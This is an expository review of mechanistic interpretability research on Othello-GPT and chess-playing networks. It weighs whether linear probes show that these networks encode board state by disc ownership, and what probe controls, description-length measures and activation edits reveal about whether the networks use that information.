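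Separate heads for the two players' moves solve this problem. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) traces an example in an Othello network. White plays both move 6 and move 8, so a disc that White owned at move 6 has the same label at move 8, and one head copies that label across. Black plays move 7, so three discs labelled "mine" at that move have to count as the opponent's at move 8, and a different head retrieves those. In each of the three cases examined, a single head supplied slightly more than the layer's net contribution and the others supplied almost none. Their attention patterns suggest that the first head specialises in the player's own moves and the second in the opponent's.

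In a sample game, Hazineh and colleagues classified nearly all the attention heads in the third and fourth layers of their eight-layer network as attending to one player's moves, compared with about a quarter in the last two layers. They found such heads even in a single-layer network.

The attention heads that Nanda and colleagues describe switch between odd and even moves every turn, following whichever player is about to move. A head that served a colour encoding could instead attend to Black's moves throughout the game. Separating Black's moves from White's would by itself be weak evidence for labelling by owner, since the tokens don't mark who played them and any network tracking the board has to work that out.

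## Is part of the computation hidden in the ownership label?

A critic could accept that colour is the product of owner and turn and still deny that Othello-GPT represents the board linearly. Converting colours into owners takes the same kind of product, m = c × t. This is XOR again, which a linear probe cannot compute, and Nanda and colleagues applied it to every disc before they trained their probe. Sceptics had suspected that the original nonlinear probe was computing XOR in its hidden layer, in which case its success reflected the probe's computation rather than the network's. By the same standard, a linear probe proves little if the labelling code has already done the nonlinear part. On this view, the board is as nonlinear as Li and colleagues first thought, and Nanda and colleagues just moved the nonlinear step into the labelling code, where nobody was checking for it.

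### Making any probe succeed

The worry is more serious in general, because a researcher with enough freedom over the labels can make any linear probe succeed. For example, they could take the failed colour probe and swap the label of every disc it gets wrong. The probe would then match every label without retraining, so the new variable would count as perfectly "linear". But the variable would be worthless, since the same method works on an untrained network or a table of random numbers.

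Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, who co-wrote the original Othello paper, describe this problem in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025). They point out that any function of the activations represents something if that thing can be defined as whatever the function outputs. To prevent this, they require two functions to be simple: the one that reads the variable from the activations, and the one that computes the variable from the state of the world. If the world has no exact mathematical description, they accept a function that a person could understand, and they admit that this standard is vague. Ownership easily meets the requirement, because one can compute it by reading the board and swapping the colours if White is about to move. The doctored colour labels fail, because nobody can compute them from the game without running the network and the probe.

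Simplicity does not always pick out a single variable, however. In Wattenberg's gravity example, a neuron stores the square of the distance between two objects. If the distances are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, a linear probe for distance explains 94% of the variance, with estimates that are too high at both ends of the range and too low in the middle. A linear probe for squared distance is exact. But a network could also compute the force with logarithms, which turn Newton's law into a sum:

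log F = log G + log m₁ + log m₂ − 2 log d

In that network, log d would be the linear variable, and both d and d² would look nonlinear. Nanda and colleagues conclude that what counts as a natural feature "may be in the eye of the beholder". They may be right, but relabelling distance as squared distance hides nothing and adds no information, because each determines the other. The ownership label does add information, because a disc's colour alone doesn't determine whose it is.

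### What the turn contributes

The turn goes into the labels, but the probe never receives it. On a new game the probe gets only the activation, and from that it has to identify the discs that belong to the player about to move. If the activation didn't carry this information in linear form, no choice of labels could put it there. Ownership is therefore linearly readable whatever one thinks of the labels. The critic's real target is the further claim that the *board* is linear, because somebody still has to multiply by the turn to get a coloured board out of the probe's answers:

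ĉ = t × sign(w · x + b)

This amounts to a single colour probe whose sign depends on the turn. The same t applies to all 64 squares, so in any position it reverses the labels of all the discs or none of them. The hard part of tracking an Othello board is working out which discs have flipped, and t carries no information about that.

Nanda's first experiment used separate colour probes for odd and even moves, so it needed no relabelling. Sorting positions by move number still uses the turn, but it can't give a probe the colour of any disc.

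The researchers used whose turn it was, and the activations also contained that information. The nonlinear probe recovered a disc's colour from the activation alone, and the linear probe recovered its owner from the same activation. Together, the colour and owner of any disc determine whose turn it is.

Passes are an exception. Working out that a player had no legal move requires knowing the whole board, so correct ownership labels after a pass do contain some computation. This can't explain much of the result, though, because Nanda's near-perfect probes came from games without passes.

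The relabelling would have failed on a network that stored colour and turn on separate axes, so it isn't a trick that makes any board look linear.

Most relabellings of this type would fail on Othello-GPT as well. A researcher could swap black and white at any of 2⁵⁹ sets of move numbers, since there are 59 moves. Only two sets, all the even moves and all the odd moves, produce a target with one consistent direction, because the colour direction reverses at every move. Even a researcher who searched every set would be choosing only 59 bits, far too few to fit the roughly two million discs in 1,000 test games.

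### Controls and description length

Most of the standard checks on probes test for a different problem, which is that a powerful probe can learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this on ELMo, a language model from 2018. They gave each word a random part-of-speech tag that stayed the same in every sentence, then trained probes to predict these tags from ELMo's activations. Because the tags are random, a probe can learn them only by memorizing each word's tag. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on real tags minus its accuracy on random ones.

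A linear probe was right on 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random ones. Adding a hidden layer barely changed the accuracy on real tags, at 97.3%, but raised it on random tags to 92.8%. This is reassuring about Othello-GPT, because its ownership result comes from a linear probe, which is worse at memorizing. But the comparison doesn't address whether part of the computation is hidden in the ownership labels.

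Pimentel and colleagues object that random tags make the control task unrealistic. The word "love" would always be a noun or always a verb, whereas its real tag depends on the sentence. The best possible model of the control task also only memorizes which tag goes with each word. The same problem would arise in Othello, because a disc's owner changes during the game, while a random label permanently attached to each move would not.

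A control can instead target a specific shortcut that a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patches from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognizing the position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position. The real probes beat this control by an average of 28 points of AUROC on one model and 26 on another. The equivalent in Othello would be to shuffle the ownership labels among discs with the same placement history. A control probe could then learn who had placed each disc but nothing about flips.

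Charles Jin and Martin Rinard changed what the labels mean to test whether a probe was doing the computation itself. They first trained probes to predict program states from the activations of a language model trained on programs. Then they gave the programming instructions new meanings, worked out which states the same programs would now produce, and trained new probes to predict those states from the old activations. A probe that was interpreting the programs by itself should learn either set of states about equally well. For Othello, one could recompute every board from the same moves as if diagonally trapped discs never flipped, and see whether a linear probe still gets 99% of the squares right.

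Description length is the most useful of these ideas for judging a relabelling, because it measures the extra information in bits. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations but only Alice has the labels. They ask how many bits Alice must send for Bob to reconstruct the labels, including any bits needed to communicate the probe. In one version, Alice sends the labels in blocks. After each block, both train a probe on everything sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block. A label takes almost no bits if the probe predicts it confidently and correctly, and one bit if the probe gives it fifty-fifty odds.

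This measure can distinguish tasks that accuracy does not. On ELMo's lowest layer, Voita and Titov's probe was more accurate on Hewitt and Liang's random tags than on the real ones, 96.3% compared with 93.7%. Yet the random tags took 302 kilobits to send, compared with 173 for the real ones.

The published accuracies give a rough estimate of the number of bits needed for Othello. An average board has 34 discs. With the linear colour probe, which gives nearly fifty-fifty odds on each disc, sending the colours takes about 34 bits per board. The best ownership probe is right on 99.6% of squares. If its confidence matches its accuracy and all its mistakes confuse "mine" with "yours", sending the owners takes about 2 bits. To convert owners into colours, Bob also needs to know whose turn it is, which takes at most one more bit. The total falls from about 34 bits to about 3, and the two probes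 have the same number of weights, so the reduction doesn't come from a larger probe.

By this measure, the doctored colour labels don't reduce the information Bob needs. He would also need a list of the swapped discs, and for a probe that is barely better than guessing, that list contains about as much information as the colours themselves.

### Labels that contain real work

Suppose a researcher labelled each square by whether the player about to move could legally play there, and a linear probe predicted these labels well. This would show that the network had worked out the legal moves, but not that it represented the board linearly. Computing the labels requires searching in up to eight directions from each empty square for discs that a move would trap. Many boards also share the same legal moves, so one extra bit would not be enough to recover the discs from the labels.

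Another problem with this label is that the network learned to output legal moves. Its final step is linear, so a linear probe on the last layer should find legal moves in any network that plays well. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg exclude such cases by calling a world model *emergent* only if no equally simple function can compute it from the network's output. They also call a world model *learned* only if no equally simple function can compute it from the raw input.

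### How much does the move list give away?

The input condition matters for Othello because the moves reveal part of the board directly. Li and colleagues left out a separate test for filled squares because a linear function of the move list already identifies them. Who placed each disc is almost as easy to work out from the moves, but the way they are numbered affects whether this information suits colour or ownership labels. If they are numbered from the start of a game without passes, Black plays the odd ones, which suits colour labels. Numbering them back from the latest move suits ownership labels, because the odd ones then belong to the opponent of the player about to move.

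Random networks would be a natural baseline, but the published figures cover only half of the comparison. Li and colleagues used colour labels, and Nanda and colleagues don't say which labels they used.

Garg tried classifiers on three summaries of the game, none of which included flips. The most detailed summary recorded who placed each disc. The table gives the accuracy of the selected classifier for each summary, followed by the accuracy of the probes on Othello-GPT.

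| Available information | Colour | Ownership |
|---|---:|---:|
| Move number and square | 62% | 62% |
| Also the last four moves | 66% | 66% |
| Also who placed each disc, and when | 80% | 81% |
| Network activations, linear probe | 74.5% | 98.6% |
| Network activations, nonlinear probe | 89.2% | 98.5% |

If the ownership label made the task easier by itself, the first three rows should also improve from left to right, but they hardly change. The largest gain among linear classifiers was from 76% to 80%, even though Garg recorded whether the player about to move or the opponent had placed each disc, which should favour the ownership label. The same change of labels raised a linear probe's accuracy on the network's activations by 24 points.

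Garg treats the best accuracy without flips as a floor and measures how much of the remaining distance to 100% a probe covers. The linear ownership probe covers 92% of that distance, and the nonlinear colour probe covers 45%.

This floor also helps explain the puzzling 90.9% accuracy that Nanda and colleagues report for ownership at the earliest activation they probed, which probably comes from after the first layer. Who placed each disc could account for about 81 points of it. Information about flips could add the other 19 points, and the probe gains about 10 of these. On filled squares alone, guessing that each disc belongs to whoever placed it is right 65% of the time, while the probe is right about 83% of the time, assuming it makes no mistakes about which squares are empty. So the early probe seems to reflect roughly half of the information about flips.

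That estimate may overstate what the network computes. Garg's classifiers learned from about 4,700 positions per square, whereas the ownership probes had up to 3.5 million games. More training might raise the floor, and Garg notes that a classifier with a rough rule for flips would raise it too. Still, one layer could plausibly do this much, since Hazineh and colleagues found similar ownership accuracy after the first layer in networks with one, four and eight layers. There is much less doubt about the later layers, where the best probe's 99.6% accuracy implies that it identifies the owner of about 99% of discs.

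### Random features and rebuilt information

Kutluozen and colleagues found that linear probes can also succeed on untrained networks. They show that this happens for any sufficiently smooth variable once there are enough random features, so they recommend also predicting the activations from the variables to see how much of the activations' variation the variables explain.

In their simulation with 1,024 hidden units, the two variables explained about 20% of the variation in the random network's activations. They explained 78% in a network trained without a penalty on large weights, and 99% in one trained with a strong penalty. The six pretrained vision models they tested fell between the random and trained extremes.

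Random features are a poor explanation for Othello-GPT's probe results, though. A random mixture of the moves rich enough to make ownership readable would probably make colour readable too, since the two are about equally complicated functions of the moves. In Othello-GPT, ownership can be read almost perfectly, but colour barely better than by guessing. Kutluozen and colleagues also suggest testing a probe under conditions it wasn't trained on. Nanda did this by applying his odd-move probe to even moves, where it did fairly well. None of this shows that ownership dominates the activations, which is the stricter property the reverse test measures.

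Nonlinear probes have a related weakness. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (Steier, 2026) studied six networks that predict the properties of molecules. Steier used linear regression to remove information about each molecule's composition from the activations, then tried to predict its average atomic mass, which depends only on composition. Linear probes could not predict the mass in any of the networks. Boosted decision trees, a nonlinear method, still explained 68% to 95% of the variance, because the linear removal had left nonlinear information about composition that the trees could combine.

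The cases are not quite the same, because nobody had removed colour from Othello-GPT's activations, but a nonlinear colour probe can likewise assemble its answer from parts. Both methods need an XOR to get from owner to colour. The nonlinear probe hides this computation more than the ownership labels do, because it does the XOR in trained weights that are hard to inspect, while the labels do it in a line of code that anyone can read.

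### When is a relabelling fair?

A fair relabelling must be computable from the state of the world, without using the network's activations or the probe's mistakes. It must also add little information compared with what the probe recovers. One bit for whose turn it is, shared by the whole board, meets this condition. But a separate bit for each square could turn any board into any other, so a probe's success on such labels would not be evidence of what the network represents.

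The researcher should also be able to recover the original variable from the new one and the added context. If they can't, as with legal moves, the result may still be interesting, but it doesn't overturn a negative result about the original variable. Even if they can, the conclusion should name the variable that worked. For Othello-GPT, the researcher can conclude that ownership is linear, but it would be false to say that colour is.

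Researchers also need to test simple baselines on the new labels, because a relabelling that raises the baseline as much as the probe's score has only made the task easier. Someone who tries hundreds of labellings and reports the best one needs stronger evidence than someone who had a prior reason to try that labelling, and should at least confirm the result on new data. Nanda had a prior reason, because he had noticed before training any probes that neuron 1393's activity made sense only in terms of the player about to move.

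## Does the network use disc ownership to choose moves?

Even a near-perfect probe does not show that a network uses a variable. If the next layer multiplies part of the activation by zero, a probe can still read that part, but changing it will never change the output. Othello-GPT might hold disc ownership without using it, perhaps as a by-product of working out the legal moves, since the legal moves alone reveal much of the board.

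Researchers can test this by intervening on the activations partway through a run so that one disc appears to have a different state, then checking which moves the network predicts. If the predictions are legal on the edited board instead of the real one, later layers must be responding to the change.

### Two ways to edit a disc

Li and colleagues edited the board through their nonlinear colour probe. Such a probe has no fixed direction for "black", so they took gradient descent, the procedure that normally adjusts a network's weights, and used it to adjust the activation instead:

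x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

Here p(x) is the board that the probe reads from the activation x, B′ is the same board with one disc changed, and L is the cross-entropy loss, which is larger the more the two differ. The derivative points in the direction that increases the loss fastest, so each step moves x the opposite way, and α sets the step size. The team edited only the activation at the latest move, starting at a middle layer and repeating the edit at every later layer. They also tried penalising changes to the other 63 squares, but saw no clear benefit.

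Nanda and colleagues replaced this procedure with one addition per layer:

x′ = x + αv

The vector v is the linear probe's direction for MINE, YOURS or EMPTY on the chosen square. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) applies the same kind of edit to a network trained on chess.

Edits through a colour probe may work on a network that encodes ownership because colour depends on ownership. Suppose the probe's hidden layer computes a disc's colour as c = m × t, where m is the owner and t is the turn. The derivative of c with respect to m is t, which is +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. To turn a disc black, gradient descent therefore pushes m up on Black's turn and down on White's, which is the correct ownership edit in both cases. Nanda had taken the success of these edits as moderate evidence for a nonlinear encoding, but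 if this explanation is right, they would also have succeeded with a linear encoding of ownership.

### Results on edited boards

Li and colleagues built 1,000 test cases from positions that can be reached by legal play and 1,000 from positions that cannot. Each case consists of a partial game, a square and a new state for that square. For an edited board with N legal moves, they took the network's top N predictions and counted as errors any illegal moves among them and any legal moves missing from them.

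Nanda and colleagues adopted the same set-up and scoring, and added tests in which they erased a disc. These are their average errors per case:

| Edit | No edit | Gradient descent | Vector addition |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flip a disc | 2.723 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Flip a disc after move 30 | 1.988 | – | 0.112 |
| Subtract the FLIPPED direction | 1.686 | – | 0.486 |

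The errors come in pairs, because each illegal move on a list of N displaces a legal one, so an average of 0.10 means at least 95% of the cases had no errors. The difference between 0.10 and 0.12 is too small to favour either method on accuracy, but the vector is much simpler.

Memorized games cannot explain these results. Li and colleagues' edits reduced the average error from 2.59 to 0.06 on positions that legal play cannot reach. Erasing a disc also takes the network outside its training data, because filled squares stay filled in the training games. However, erasing can't distinguish colour from ownership, because both sets of labels include EMPTY.

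The edits also answer the objection that the board might be only a by-product of the legal moves. On the diagonal C0, D1, E2, changing E2 from the opponent's disc to the player's own makes C0 legal if C0 is empty and D1 belongs to the opponent, but otherwise has no effect along that line. If the edit acted directly on the move scores, the same vector would raise C0's score by the same amount whatever was on D1. Later layers have to combine the edited disc with the rest of the board to get nearly every case right.

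Li and colleagues also measured which discs mattered for a given prediction by editing each square in turn and recording the change in the probability of the network's top move. The network trained on random games was most sensitive to the squares that made the move legal. The network trained on championship games was also sensitive to many other squares, as one might expect if good moves depend on more of the board. The method misses some relevant discs when a move traps discs along two lines, because breaking one line leaves the move legal and so the edit has little effect.

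The last row of the table is harder to interpret. Nanda and colleagues found a direction for discs that the latest move flipped, and they subtracted it to see whether the network would treat a flipped disc as still belonging to its old owner. This removed about 71% of the errors, compared with 96% for the ordinary ownership edit. They took this as evidence that the network uses the FLIPPED feature. But a disc that has just flipped always belongs to the player who just moved, so it is always labelled YOURS. The FLIPPED direction may well contain some of the YOURS direction, in which case subtracting it would be a weak ownership edit.

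### Where edits work

Nanda and colleagues had to edit several layers before the predictions changed reliably, because later layers can undo an edit. In one game, Li and colleagues flipped the disc on C4 at one layer, and the next layer restored its true state. When they repeated the edit at later layers, the network stopped reversing it. Attention heads can bring back information about the real board by reading the activations at earlier moves, which the edit doesn't change.

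Nanda and colleagues suggest that later layers may also use what earlier layers wrote into the residual stream before the edit. They also raise the possibility of self-repair, in which a network compensates for damage to one of its parts. McGrath and colleagues observed this in language models and named it *The Hydra Effect* (2023). Either way, the strength of an edit at one layer is a poor measure of how much the network normally relies on ownership there.

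Single-layer edits can work, though. Hazineh and colleagues compared two possible next moves at the same point in a game. They ran the network on the second move, then replaced its activation at a single layer with one representing the board after the first move. If the network uses the board, its predictions should resemble those it makes after the first move. This test is stricter than checking legality, because it compares the edited run with the network's behaviour on the target board. Over 50 games, the edit worked mostly in the middle layers and early in the game.

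Editing ownership in the last two layers had no effect, even though linear probes read it there almost as well as anywhere. By then the network has probably finished using the board to find legal moves. Li and colleagues similarly note that when they edited only the deepest layers with their own method, the network had too little computation left to adapt. The layer where a probe works best may therefore not be the best one to edit.

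Hazineh and colleagues also trained networks with a single layer. The smallest predicted legal moves about 95% of the time, and a linear probe could read much of the board from it, but editing the board did not change its moves in the expected way. They conclude that the network encodes the board without using it. This is a clear example of readable but unused information, but it is somewhat special because the probe reads the activation after the only layer. Only the output step follows, and apart from normalization it is a weighted sum for each move, which cannot compute whether D1 and E2 together make C0 legal. A network with only four layers and one attention head per layer gave results similar to those of the eight-layer network.

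Baldwin, in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT’s Emergent Representations*, tried a more drastic edit on a newly trained network with the same architecture. Baldwin chose a complete board, rather than changing one disc, and used the inverse of the linear probe to calculate an activation that would represent that board. This activation replaced the entire residual stream at the latest move, including any information that the board probe did not capture. The network's predictions were imperfect but clearly separated the new board's legal moves from its illegal ones. Across about 28,000 tests, the edit worked best after layers 4 and 5, although probe accuracy peaked at layer 6.

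Baldwin also found that an edit can change more than the researcher intended. In one position, flipping the disc on A1 should have left the legal moves unchanged, but the edit also flipped B2 on the network's internal board. The network then gave a low probability to B4, which was legal on the intended board. Probe directions for neighbouring squares overlap, and it is unclear whether the overlap comes from the network's encoding or from the probe, which may use B2 as a clue to A1. As in the two-feature example at the start, adding the best direction for reading one feature to the activation may disturb another feature.

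### Does the network use ownership or colour?

Successful edits alone don't favour ownership over colour. "Mine" means black on Black's turn and white on White's, so pushing a disc towards MINE is the same edit as pushing it towards the current player's colour. It therefore matters that Nanda and colleagues' probe has one MINE vector for each square, which they add with the same sign on both players' turns.

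The average error after the edit was 0.10. It would have been about 1.4 if later layers read colour, rather than ownership, along a direction u, assuming each player was about to move in half of the cases. Turning an opponent's disc into the player's own would then require adding u on Black's turn and subtracting it on White's, so a single vector with a fixed sign would work for only one player. For the other, it would push the disc further towards the colour it already had and leave the moves unchanged. The average error would therefore be slightly more than half of the unedited error.

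None of these studies reports separate results for Black's and White's turns. Hazineh and colleagues come closest, because they plot their results by game length, which determines whose turn it is unless someone has passed. But they discuss only the difference between early and late games. The average from Nanda and colleagues does limit how much the results could differ between the two players. At most 5% of their cases contain an error. If White was about to move in half of the cases, the edit would fail on at most 10% of White's turns, even if every error fell on those turns.

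A second test is to edit the network's representation of whose turn it is. A network that stored disc colours would use the turn when computing the legal moves, so reversing it just before that point should change the moves without changing the represented discs. A network that stores ownership needs the turn earlier, to compute which discs belong to the current player.

Baldwin's results fit ownership better. A linear probe identified the next player with more than 99% accuracy, and Baldwin used its direction to reverse the turn. When this edit was made after layer 1, the network's internal board at first stayed the same, but over the next few layers the network rebuilt it with the owners mostly swapped. In one example, the final predictions were nearly right for the other player but included two illegal moves. The average error was lowest for edits at layer 1, and edits at later layers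 had to be stronger to change the output. Turn edits worked badly during the first several moves of a game.

This may also explain why a possible flaw in the gradient method did little damage. If the colour probe computes m × t, gradient descent can change a disc's colour by changing either its owner or the turn, and it probably changes both. But Li and colleagues got their best results by starting at layer 4, when the network has already computed most of the ownership, so a small change to the turn would no longer matter much.

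### What the later layers do with ownership

Nanda's neuron 1393 suggested that individual neurons detect patterns of disc ownership that make a move legal. Singh, Wen and colleagues searched for such neurons systematically in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025). For each neuron, they trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to predict its activity from the owner of each disc, the latest move and the discs it flipped. Trees with at most four questions in a row explained more than 70% of the variance in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5.

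Singh and colleagues then tested whether these neurons affect the network's predictions of the moves they seem to detect. For each playable square, the researchers picked two lines that could make a move there legal and switched off the neurons associated with one. Outside the central sixteen squares, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions where it was legal along that line, compared with 0.76% where it was legal along the other. The effect is specific to the line, but in most positions the move kept much of its probability, and the researchers infer that the network has other ways of predicting it. Their trees received only ownership labels, so the experiment does not compare ownership with colour.

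A linear probe for the whole board has 192 directions, one for each combination of a square and a state. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, found that most of this information fits a simpler pattern. They gave each square s a vector r and each state c a vector f, and computed the score for that combination as

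rₛᵀ B f꜀

where B is a matrix obtained linearly from the activation. With 52 numbers per square and only two per state, this probe was 99% accurate and had 57.5% as many weights as the ordinary one. One of the main axes among the states separates empty from filled squares, and the other separates the player's discs from the opponent's. So the distinction between "mine" and "yours" has a common form across the board.

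Edits based on this probe and on ordinary linear directions both produced almost no errors on 1,000 test cases, even when they changed several discs at once. But Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg tried every combination of ten edit strengths on each case. If they kept the best one, as their description suggests, the results show that a suitable combination exists but not that a researcher could choose it in advance. They also decline to claim that the network separates squares from owners in this way.

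Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) studied illegal moves in *From States to Dynamics*. Linear probes on the activations after layer 5 could separate legal moves from illegal ones. They could also distinguish three kinds of illegal move: moves onto filled squares, moves that trap nothing and moves that would have been legal for the other player. The last kind depends on which player owns each disc, but a network that represents colour and turn separately could make the same distinction. Cao and colleagues leave interventions to future work, so their results do not show that the network uses any of these directions.

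### Removing ownership instead of changing it

If editing the ownership directions changes the network's moves, then later layers respond to those directions. This doesn't show that the layers need them, since the network may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere. A natural test is to delete the directions and see what the network can still do.

Singh and colleagues did part of this. They trained a probe for each square on the activations after layer 5, removed the two directions that it used to tell the three states apart, and trained a new probe on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%. They conclude that the network has only one linear representation of the board. If they are right, the ownership edits are easier to interpret, because the network has no linear backup at that layer from which it could recover the old board.

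Always answering "empty" would be right about 47% of the time on Li and colleagues' figures, so it is strange that the new probe scored only 33%, which Singh and colleagues call random. A guesser would score 33% if the researchers weighted the three states equally, but they do not mention doing so. The new probe may instead have trained badly. Singh and colleagues also did not measure the network's moves after the removal, so the experiment does not show whether the network needs these directions.

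Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, got the opposite result on other small networks. The networks' tasks included tracking whether a string contained an odd number of ones so far, and how deeply brackets were nested. In one network, a probe scored 98.7%, and after Jiang removed its direction, a new probe scored 98.8%. Removing every direction the original probe used did not prevent this either.

Jiang explains this with an activation that stores a variable y twice, as (y, y). A probe may read only the first coordinate. If a researcher deletes that coordinate, a new probe can still read y from the second. If the network also reads the first coordinate, its output will get worse even though y is still available. If it reads the second, its output won't change. Neither outcome shows whether the network needs y.

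A better test is to keep training linear probes and deleting their directions until no linear probe beats chance, then run the network. Jiang did this for the odd-ones task and for one that involved combining permutations. In nine of ten comparisons, the networks lost between 78% and 98% of their advantage over guessing, compared with at most 4% when the same number of random directions were deleted. In one training run of the tenth comparison, no linear probe could read the variable at the tested layer after 23 deletions, yet the network performed as well as before. The same experiment on Othello-GPT would delete ownership at one layer and then count illegal moves. It would show whether the network needs a linear encoding of ownership at that layer, which the edits cannot show.

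### Other routes to a legal move

If the network always computed the board before the moves, the complete board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. Nanda and colleagues checked this by finding the first layer where their probes got all 64 squares right and the first layer where applying the network's final output step early gave the correct moves. From about move 30, the correct moves sometimes appeared before the complete board, and this became more common as the game went on.

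The pattern remained when Nanda and colleagues required only 90% of the board, or only the squares that made the legal moves possible. So it probably didn't arise just because the original test required every square, which may not be necessary for finding the legal moves. Late in the game, most empty squares are legal moves, so the network may use simpler rules, such as checking whether an empty square has the right neighbours.

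Even then, ownership affects the result. Flipping a disc after move 30 led to an average error of only 0.112, as the table shows. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several circuits for finding moves, or that it makes a rough prediction early and refines it later using the board. Because they added their vectors at every layer, the endgame test doesn't show which explanation is right.

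The version trained on championship games may rely on its board even less consistently. Cao and colleagues cite work by Vafa and colleagues, who found that this version does not treat identical boards as equivalent, so it may predict a move after one opening but not after another that leads to the same position. The vector edits described above were all made on Othello networks trained on random games, so they do not show that the championship version uses ownership the same way.

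### When a successful edit misleads

An edit can produce the expected output without changing anything the network normally uses. Makelov, Lange and colleagues, including Nanda, explained how this can happen in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). Suppose an activation has two coordinates, (u, d). The coordinate u is +1 or −1 and tracks some feature, but it has no effect on later layers. Changing d would affect those layers, but d is always zero in normal use.

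A researcher copies the part of the activation that lies along the direction (1, 1) from a run with u = 1 into a run with u = −1. The activation in the second run changes from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). This switches on d, a pathway that was dormant, and the output changes. The researcher may wrongly conclude from this change that the network uses u.

A dormant pathway is a less likely explanation of the Othello results. The risk is greatest when researchers search for the direction that changes the output most, because that direction is likely to include d. Nanda and colleagues trained their probes only to read the board, and such training is unlikely to pick up a coordinate that never varies. A dormant pathway would also have to produce the right answer on hundreds of different boards, taking into account all the discs that the edit left unchanged. Still, they chose the strength of the edits and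 which layers to edit by looking at the output, and an activation pushed far outside its normal range could have effects that it never has in an ordinary game.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) raise a more general problem in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They consider tests in which researchers match a network's activations to an algorithm's variables, edit those variables, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. They prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, a match exists between any network and any algorithm if the function connecting them can be arbitrarily complex. In one experiment, they achieved a perfect match with randomly initialized language models that could not do the task.

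The doctored colour labels could make any probe succeed because they gave the researcher too much freedom over the variable, and a similar problem arises with too much freedom over the function that connects the variable to the activations. Li and colleagues' probe limited this freedom, since it had a single hidden layer and could not read the board from a random network. But their edits recalculated the change for every activation, and that calculation may have done some of the translation from colour to ownership. Adding a fixed vector leaves much less room for this, so the vector edits are stronger evidence that Othello-GPT uses ownership to choose its moves.

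## Did the same thing happen with chess and other tracked states?

Chess is the closest parallel to Othello, but nobody had claimed that a chess network represents the board nonlinearly, so there was no negative result to overturn. Work on other tracked states has replaced the full state with quite different variables, such as the part that matters for a goal, an observer's probabilities, or the set of legal moves. Some of these variables contain less information than the full state, so in those cases a probe that failed to find the full state may have been right.

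### Chess

The methods that found a linear representation of the board in an Othello network trained on random games gave poor results on a network trained on human games. Karvonen (2024), in *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, suspected that the network had too few human games to learn from, and turned to chess, where millions are available. Karvonen trained networks with 8 or 16 layers to predict the next character of games in standard notation, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". Those trained on 16 million games from the website Lichess made legal moves more than 99% of the time.

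A linear probe classified each square as empty or as one of six piece types in either colour, giving 13 options. It was 86% accurate when trained on both players' turns and 98.0% to 99.2% accurate, depending on the network, when trained only on White's turns. On untrained networks, the accuracy was about 71%. Karvonen repeated the work more carefully for *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, where the best probes were 99.1% and 99.6% accurate, compared with about 75% on untrained networks.

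Karvonen describes the successful probes as using "mine" and "yours" but did not test those labels as the Othello study did. The first set of probes read the activation at each full stop in the notation, just before White moves, where "my pawn" and "white pawn" are the same label. Karvonen trained a second set for Black's turns, where "my pawn" always means "black pawn". The 86% probe and the 99% probes therefore differed in the positions they covered, but could have used the same labels.

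Nanda's first Othello experiment had the same design, but Nanda also showed that the two sets of probes pointed in nearly opposite directions and that one set worked on the other's positions. Karvonen reports neither check, so the drop to 86% could have another cause. The pooled probe had to read Black's turns at a space and White's at a full stop, and the network may store the board somewhat differently at different characters.

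The 86% score is about halfway between those of the untrained networks and the best probes, so it isn't a clear failure either. Part of the reason may be that a chess piece's colour is easier to guess than an Othello disc's. Pieces never change colour, and each side starts at its own end of the board, so a knight near White's end is usually white. Even a probe that recognized every piece but assigned colours at random would score 81% with 24 pieces on the board and 86% with 18. The pooled result is therefore compatible with a network that encodes ownership and not colour, but it is much weaker evidence for this than the Othello result.

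Karvonen also tested whether the network used its internal board by picking a piece the network was about to move, subtracting that piece's probe direction from the activations, and sampling five new moves. Over 5,000 positions, 92.0% of the 16-layer network's moves were legal on the board without the piece, compared with 40.5% without the edit. The edits had side effects, and in one example they made the other pawns less distinct on the internal board. The edits show that the network uses its representation of the pieces but, like the probes, they can't separate ownership from colour.

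### Features found without labels

With a sparse autoencoder, researchers do not have to choose a target in advance. It is a network that learns to rebuild each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, from a list of thousands. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate each feature and try to work out what it stands for.

In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained more than 500 sparse autoencoders for each game. They found that the interpretable features usually described the board relative to the player about to move, as in "my king is pinned" rather than "the white king is pinned". This is better evidence for ownership in chess than the split probes, because the autoencoders were trained without labels. But the team does not say how many features were relative in this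 way, and it scored features only at White's turns to avoid dealing with the change in perspective.

The best autoencoders' features reconstructed the board with a score of 0.85 for chess and 0.95 for Othello, where 1 is perfect. Linear probes scored 0.98 and 0.99. So an autoencoder may help a researcher find a variable they had not considered, but its features miss some of what a probe can recover once the researcher knows what to look for.

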